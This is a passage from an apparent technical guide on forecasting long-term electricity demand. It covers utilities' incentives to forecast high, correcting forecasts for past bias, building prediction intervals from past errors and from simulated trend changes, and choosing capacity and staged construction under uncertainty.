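Few studies have tested expert adjustments to demand forecasts several years ahead. The closest evidence comes from economics. At long horizons, Britain's official productivity forecasts did worse than a simple rule, and growth forecasts by International Monetary Fund and World Bank staff were too optimistic.

These were mostly judgements about general growth. An adjustment for a signed contract or a factory closure adds a fact that the model doesn't have, so it has a better chance of helping. Experts can still misjudge the size and date of the change in demand.

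A company can test whether its experts' adjustments improve the forecast by saving the versions before and after each adjustment, along with the reason for it. It can then compare the signed errors of the two versions at each horizon.

### Who supplies the numbers and who pays

The people who supply project figures often have reasons to make them high. A developer who asks for too little power may have to wait years for more. At the California workshop, a PG&E planner said customers want to build only once, so they request what a site will ultimately need. He added that they can't choose any number they like, because the utility calculates the figure from their equipment.

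Regulated utilities usually earn a return on what they invest, while customers bear much of the cost of unused equipment. A utility that can't serve a new factory also faces immediate complaints, whereas the cost of spare capacity is spread over many bills. These incentives may favor high forecasts, but that doesn't mean utilities inflate them deliberately.

The utilities' strongest argument for planning high is that they don't know where cancellations will occur. Suppose 15 customers each want 10 megawatts on a different local line, and one will cancel. The whole system needs only 140 megawatts, but the planner has to prepare all 15 lines because it doesn't know which one will go unused. A Southern California Edison manager made this argument at the workshop, with the same one-in-15 cancellation rate. PG&E likewise plans a connection for every active applicant, but applies cancellation rates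 when it compares its total with the state forecast.

The argument is much weaker for power stations, which serve the whole system, so planners can rely on averages. In a presentation to state regulators in the PJM region, Wilson (2024) objected that forecasts of prospective customers' demand drive investment in power stations and transmission lines, yet those customers had "very little skin in the game". The forecasts were especially speculative 5 to 15 years ahead, and other customers could end up paying for equipment that nobody used. Wilson proposed counting only projects that were very likely to go ahead. According to an older Utility Dive article, PJM had consistently lowered its earlier forecasts, and the bias led it to buy more capacity than it needed.

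California's agencies responded by using different forecasts for different purposes. For 2030, the planning forecast of peak demand on the state's main grid is 50.5 gigawatts, while the local forecast, which includes the utilities' lists of new connections, is 58.6. The agencies used the higher figures only to study local transmission lines, and kept the previous year's forecast for power supply and major transmission. After seeing how few projects had connected, the energy commission's vice chair said keeping the lists out of the system forecast was probably a good, cautious decision.

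Contracts can move some of the risk to the customers who cause it. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists special tariffs for large loads among the tools for protecting other customers from stranded costs. Under a take-or-pay contract, for example, a data centre pays for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. Giraldez and colleagues note that such contracts reduce financial risk but do not directly make forecasts more certain. The contracts may help indirectly, since a developer who has to pay for unused power has less reason to apply at three sites.

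## Correcting for past bias and giving a range

A planner who has chosen a trend and added known projects may still have a record of forecasts that were mostly too high. Subtracting the average past error from the next forecast improves it only if the cause of those errors persists.

### When to subtract a measured bias

Suppose growth in the running example stays at 20 units a year for ten years after the slowdown, while the forecaster keeps assuming 50. Demand is now 1,160, and the latest five-year forecasts were all 150 units too high. The next five-year forecast is 1,410, and subtracting the bias lowers it to 1,260.

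| Growth over the next five years | Actual demand | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 | 1,260 | 150 | 0 |
| Returns to 50 | 1,410 | 0 | −150 |
| Rises to 80 | 1,560 | −150 | −300 |

The correction removes the whole error if growth stays slow, but doubles it if the trend reverses strongly. Subtracting 150 would also be wrong if the forecaster had already lowered the growth rate to 20, because the forecast would no longer contain the old error.

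More generally, let b be the measured bias. Suppose the next error will be b with probability p, zero with probability q and −b with probability r. The mean squared error is (p + r)b² without the correction and (q + 4r)b² with it, so subtracting the full bias helps only when

p > q + 3r.

Suppose a measured bias of b units has a 60% chance of persisting, a 30% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of reversing at the same size. Subtracting the full bias from the forecast then makes no difference to the mean squared error. The best amount to subtract is the expected error, (p − r)b, where p is the probability that the bias persists and r is the probability that it reverses. Here that is half the measured bias. If b is 150, subtracting half lowers the root mean squared error from 125 units to 101.

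The correction also comes late, because nobody knows the error of a five-year forecast until five years have passed. Suppose growth falls from 50 to 20 a year and later returns to 50, while the forecaster always adds 50 a year and subtracts the latest known five-year error. The correction takes five years to reach its full size, and it makes forecasts too low for up to five years after growth recovers. It lowers the mean squared error over the whole episode only if the slowdown lasts more than about eight years. For ten-year forecasts, the slowdown would have to last about 17 years. An analyst can test such a correction with a rolling-origin evaluation, as long as they subtract only errors already known at each origin.

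*Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) states formally that past errors are a reliable guide to future ones if the process behind the data is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. In one of the paper's simulations, every forecast had the same bias, equal to one standard deviation of the noise. For forecasts one step ahead, ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 59% when they ignored the bias and 79% when past errors set their centre and width. Demand with a changing growth rate doesn't meet the stationarity condition.

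### Eighteen quantities in federal energy projections

In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested bias correction on EIA's long-term projections of 18 quantities, including electricity sales, oil production and coal prices. They estimated past errors using data from 1985 to 2002, then tested the results on projections published from 2003 to 2014, excluding 2009.

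Correcting for past bias improved the projections for only two of the 18 quantities, coal production and household energy use. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change from the latest value, beat the official projection for ten. Kaack and colleagues attribute this to changes of trend in the test decade, such as the end of growth in electricity sales, so the result isn't a reason to assume zero growth in general.

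They also compared four ways of putting a range around each projection. The last column counts the quantities for which each method scored best.

| Source of the range | Centre | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| Past errors, unadjusted | Projection corrected for median past error | 2 |
| Past errors, recentred | Projection | 4 |
| Normal distribution with the spread of past errors | Projection | 9 |
| Normal distribution with the spread of past changes in the quantity itself | Projection | 3 |

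The scoring rule was the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards ranges that are narrow but still include the outcome. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution and y is the outcome,

score = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|.

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast gives demand an equal chance of being 1,050 or 1,150. If demand turns out to be 1,100, the score is 50 − 25 = 25. If it turns out to be 1,200, the score is 100 − 25 = 75. A single forecast of 1,100 would score 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, because the score for a forecast without a range is its absolute error.

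The normal distribution based on past errors scored significantly better than EIA's published scenarios for all 18 quantities. On average, only 14% of outcomes fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. EIA doesn't attach probabilities to its scenarios, and most scenarios change only one or a few assumptions, so they leave out much of the uncertainty. The problem has continued since the study. In its 2025 retrospective, EIA reports that natural gas production exceeded the high-supply case in some years.

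The advantage over the scenarios is convincing, but the ranking of the four methods is less so. For electricity sales, the best method scored only about 2% better than the next. The nine-year horizon had just five test forecasts, and the significance tests treated overlapping forecasts as independent.

### Building a range from past errors

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. A planner can build one from past errors in five steps.

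1. Collect the signed errors at each horizon from old forecasts or a rolling-origin evaluation.
2. Decide whether to correct for bias. If so, measure the spread around the average error. If not, measure it around zero.
3. For an 80% range, find the errors that cut off the lowest and highest tenth, or multiply the spread by 1.28 if a normal distribution is reasonable.
4. Subtract those errors from the new forecast. Since error is forecast minus actual, the largest positive error gives the bottom of the range.
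5. Check that the range doesn't get narrower at longer horizons.

The second step prevents the common mistake of leaving bias out of both the centre and the width of the range. This happens when planners don't correct the forecast for bias but still measure the spread of past errors around their average. Suppose the errors in a company's ten-year forecasts averaged 6%, with a standard deviation of 8%. Their spread around zero, which includes the bias, is √(6² + 8²), or 10%.

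Suppose a company has nine independent errors at the five-year horizon: −60, −40, −20, 0, 10, 30, 60, 90 and 150. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it has an 80% chance of falling between the smallest and the largest, because the chance for n errors is (n − 1)/(n + 1). Subtracting the largest and smallest errors from a forecast of 1,100 gives an 80% range of 950 to 1,160. The normal method uses the errors' spread around zero, 67 units, and gives 1,014 to 1,186.

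Kaack and colleagues published the standard deviation of past errors for each quantity and horizon. The table applies their figures to a hypothetical forecast of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours of US electricity sales. The upper limit is slightly further from the forecast than the lower limit because the errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Horizon | Standard deviation | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
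| 1 year | 1.5% | 3,925 to 4,078 |
| 5 years | 4.4% | 3,786 to 4,239 |
| 10 years | 8.0% | 3,628 to 4,457 |

EIA's 2006 projection for 2015 was 15% too high. That error is nearly two of these standard deviations, even though the calculation includes it.

### Too few independent errors

Collecting nine independent errors takes 45 years of outcomes at a five-year horizon and 90 years at a ten-year horizon. Few companies have records that long, and overlapping forecasts add little information. With four independent errors and a measured spread of 67 units, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 193 units.

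Several later papers try to make better use of short records. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) sets ranges from absolute past errors and averages neighbouring horizons whenever the range would otherwise shrink. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* also pools errors from neighbouring horizons. Its German data contain 1,307 forecasts of yearly economic growth spread over 525 horizons, or about 2.5 errors per horizon. For a forecast made in mid-September, the resulting 80% range is about ±0.35 percentage points for the current year and ±2 points for the next.

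Pooling can smooth erratic ranges, but it can't add a slowdown that the record doesn't contain. *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates* (2020) found that ranges based on past percentiles fail as the horizon grows relative to the length of the data. The paper improved these ranges by resampling the data, which doesn't add new episodes either.

Setting ranges from past errors is much easier for short-range forecasts. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) used past errors to set 90% ranges for day-ahead electricity forecasts. The ranges contained close to 90% of outcomes over more than twelve years, even though the errors stayed correlated over long periods. Its longest windows held 1,461 daily errors, or four years of data. Collecting as many non-overlapping errors at a ten-year horizon would take more than 14,000 years.

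### Why ranges with a fixed trend are too narrow

Forecasting software often calculates a range from the model's own formula, which assumes that the model is correct and the trend will continue. After the eight steady years in the running example, the fitted line gives a five-year forecast of 1,210 with a standard deviation of 18, so the 95% range is about 1,174 to 1,246. If growth then falls to 20, demand will be 1,060, more than eight standard deviations below the forecast.

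Lee and Scholtes give another reason for narrow ranges. The formulas usually estimate noise from how closely the model fits old data, and errors on new data tend to be larger. In one simulation, every shock was permanent, but the model's forecasts moved back toward the series' average. Its 80% ranges contained 78% of outcomes one step ahead and only 67% ten steps ahead. Ranges based on past errors did better, with 79% and 73%, but were still too narrow ten steps ahead.

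Past errors wouldn't have helped after the eight steady years, because those years included no slowdown. The planner has to allow explicitly for changes that haven't happened yet.

### Simulating future changes in trend

One way to do this is to simulate many possible futures.

1. Draw a starting level and growth rate that are consistent with the uncertainty in the fitted trend.
2. Draw the dates of future slope changes, using an assumed average frequency.
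3. Draw the size and direction of each change, then add noise.
4. Repeat several thousand times and read the range from the percentiles at each horizon.

If growth changes r times a year on average, by amounts with mean zero and variance s², the changes add rs²h³/3 to the variance of demand h years ahead. In the running example, suppose growth changes once a decade on average, by 30 units a year in either direction with equal chance. The table gives standard deviations in units of demand, starting from the broken line with a known date.

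| Source of uncertainty | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and current growth | 20 | 38 | 63 |
| Future slope changes | 5 | 61 | 173 |
| Both | 21 | 72 | 184 |

Future changes in trend add little to the uncertainty at one year but account for most of it at ten. The distribution of outcomes at five years isn't normal, because 61% of the simulated futures contain no change by then and a few contain several. About 80% of outcomes lie within 85 units of the five-year forecast of 1,100, and 95% lie within 155. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would put these limits at 92 and 141, so it would understate the risk of a very large error.

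Prophet includes a version of this simulation. By default, it places 25 possible trend changes in the history, and it simulates future changes at the same average frequency. It draws the sizes of the future changes from a distribution whose scale is the average absolute size of the fitted changes, including those close to zero.

This can produce ranges that are much too narrow after one large change. Suppose Prophet's fitted changes in the running example add up to the slowdown of 30 units a year. Their average size is then 1.2, and Prophet simulates about 2.5 changes of roughly that size each year. Because these small changes partly cancel out, unlike a single large one, they contribute a standard deviation of 17 units at five years and 49 at ten, less than a third of the figures in the table.

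Any such simulation assumes that changes will be as frequent and as large as before, unless the planner chooses other values. One change in ten years is very weak evidence of frequency, because it is statistically consistent with anything from one change in about 400 years to one in less than two. Across that range of frequencies, the contribution of slope changes at ten years runs from 28 units to 409. Records from similar utilities can help narrow the range if their changes in trend had separate causes.

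For each year from 2021 to 2025, *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) used Prophet to project the year's total emissions from data up to September. Prophet's 68% range missed the actual total in all five years, although only three months remained to forecast. If the ranges had been accurate and the years independent, the chance of this would have been about 3 in 1,000. Prophet's daily errors were smaller than those from repeating the previous year's values, but its errors for the yearly total were more than twice as large. Its daily errors probably tended to have the same sign within a year, so they added up instead of cancelling.

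### Ranges up to 50 years ahead

*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested ranges at much longer horizons. Lunsford and West used 136 yearly series of about 150 years each, covering ten subjects such as economic growth, population growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. Starting with 48 years of data, they forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and forecast again. A range for the average growth rate converts directly into a range for the final level.

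Each of the six models produced a 68% range. The table gives the median share of outcomes that fell inside the range, so figures near 68% are best. The stable series, such as economic growth, tend to return to an average, while the drifting ones, such as interest rates, may not.

| Model | Stable, 10 years | Stable, 25 years | Stable, 50 years | Drifting, 10 years | Drifting, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
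| Fixed average with independent noise | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% |
| Gradual return to an average | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% |
| Slow cycles, stable average | 64% | 58% | 49% | 35% | 22% |
| Slow cycles, permanent shifts | 77% | 86% | 92% | 63% | 61% |
| Slow cycles, persistence estimated | 73% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 39% |

The three "slow cycles" models use only long-lasting movements in the data. The fixed-average model is the closest to a demand forecast with constant growth, and its ranges were usually too narrow. But it did about as well as the better models on economic growth ten years ahead, because each year's growth was only weakly related to the previous year's. The model with gradual return to an average gave ranges about 40% wider at ten years for the stable series. Its combined score for width and accuracy was about the same,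 so the extra width was worthwhile.

Lunsford and West conclude that some models give reasonable ranges up to 25 years ahead, but none does at 50. Results varied widely around the medians. For the model with gradual return, the middle half of the results for stable series at 25 years ran from 53% to 78%. Each series provides at most ten separate forecasts at 10 years, four at 25 and two at 50, and wars and recessions affected many countries together. None of the models included structural breaks, and none of the series was electricity demand. For a utility, the study is therefore better evidence against assuming a fixed growth rate than for any one alternative.

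### Choosing how much to build

The centre of the range is the right capacity only if one unit of shortage costs as much as one unit of excess. Suppose each unit of shortage costs U and each unit of excess costs V. Adding one more unit of capacity saves U if demand exceeds capacity and wastes V if it doesn't. The planner should keep adding capacity until

chance that demand is within capacity = U/(U + V).

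If a shortage costs four times as much as an excess, the best choice is the 80th percentile of demand. In the simulation with future slope changes, that is about 1,150 units in five years' time. If an excess cost four times as much as a shortage, the best choice would be the 20th percentile, about 1,050. The planner should keep this choice separate from the forecast. If the forecaster raises the forecast to avoid shortages and the planner then adds a safety margin, the company pays for the same protection twice.

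*Shaved Ice* (Stokely, Nadgir and colleagues, 2025) describes such a decision at Snowflake, a data company that rents computers from cloud providers. Capacity bought on demand costs about 2.1 times as much as capacity under a three-year commitment. The paper weights shortages at 2.1 and unused commitments at 1, which would put the best commitment at the 68th percentile of demand. But Snowflake would have paid 1 for the committed capacity anyway, so a shortage adds only 1.1 to its costs. On price alone, the best commitment is therefore at the 52nd percentile. The higher figure would make sense if shortages also caused other problems, such as slower service.

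Stokely and colleagues also simulated the cost of ignoring growth. They compared commitments based on current demand with commitments based on a forecast that included the trend. The table shows the extra cost per million dollars of spending, by annual growth and the number of weeks between updates.

| Weeks between updates | 10% growth | 25% growth | 50% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
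| 1 | $7 | $17 | $29 | $42 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 | $67 | $207 |
| 4 | $2 | $60 | $238 | $866 |
| 8 | $33 | $277 | $1,175 | $3,613 |

At 100% growth, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the extra cost by four or five. We'd expect this because, near the best commitment, the cost of a small error is roughly proportional to its square, and the error grows in proportion to time. At 10% growth, the extra costs are tiny and don't rise steadily. Even the largest figure is under 0.4% of spending, but these horizons last weeks, while a power station commits its owner for decades. The simulation also assumed the trend was known, so it doesn't measure the cost of forecasting the wrong trend.

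### Building in stages and setting revision dates

Snowflake can add commitments at any time but usually can't reduce them, like a utility that builds plants. Stokely and colleagues recommend staggering the end dates so that some commitments expire regularly and the company can choose not to renew them if demand falls. In a four-week example with a holiday slowdown, perfect staggering saved about 1%.

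For a utility, the cost of building in stages is clearer. Suppose a 200-unit plant costs 100, while two 100-unit plants cost 60 each. Building in stages costs 120 if the company needs both plants and 60 if it needs only one. Ignoring interest, staging is cheaper on average if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the company won't need the second plant. This works only if the company can wait for better information and still finish the second plant in time.

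The construction schedule should therefore determine when the forecast is revised. If the second plant takes three years to build and the company might need it in year 7, the main review should take place just before the end of year 4. Yearly reviews before then give the forecaster time to notice a change.

The planner can also use the range to decide when to review the forecast early. In the running example, the 95% range for the reading one year ahead is about 979 to 1,061. A reading outside it would be a good reason to review early and check for an outlier, a level shift or a new slope. After a small change in slope, readings could stay inside the range for several quarters, so the planner should also keep a running total of the signed errors.
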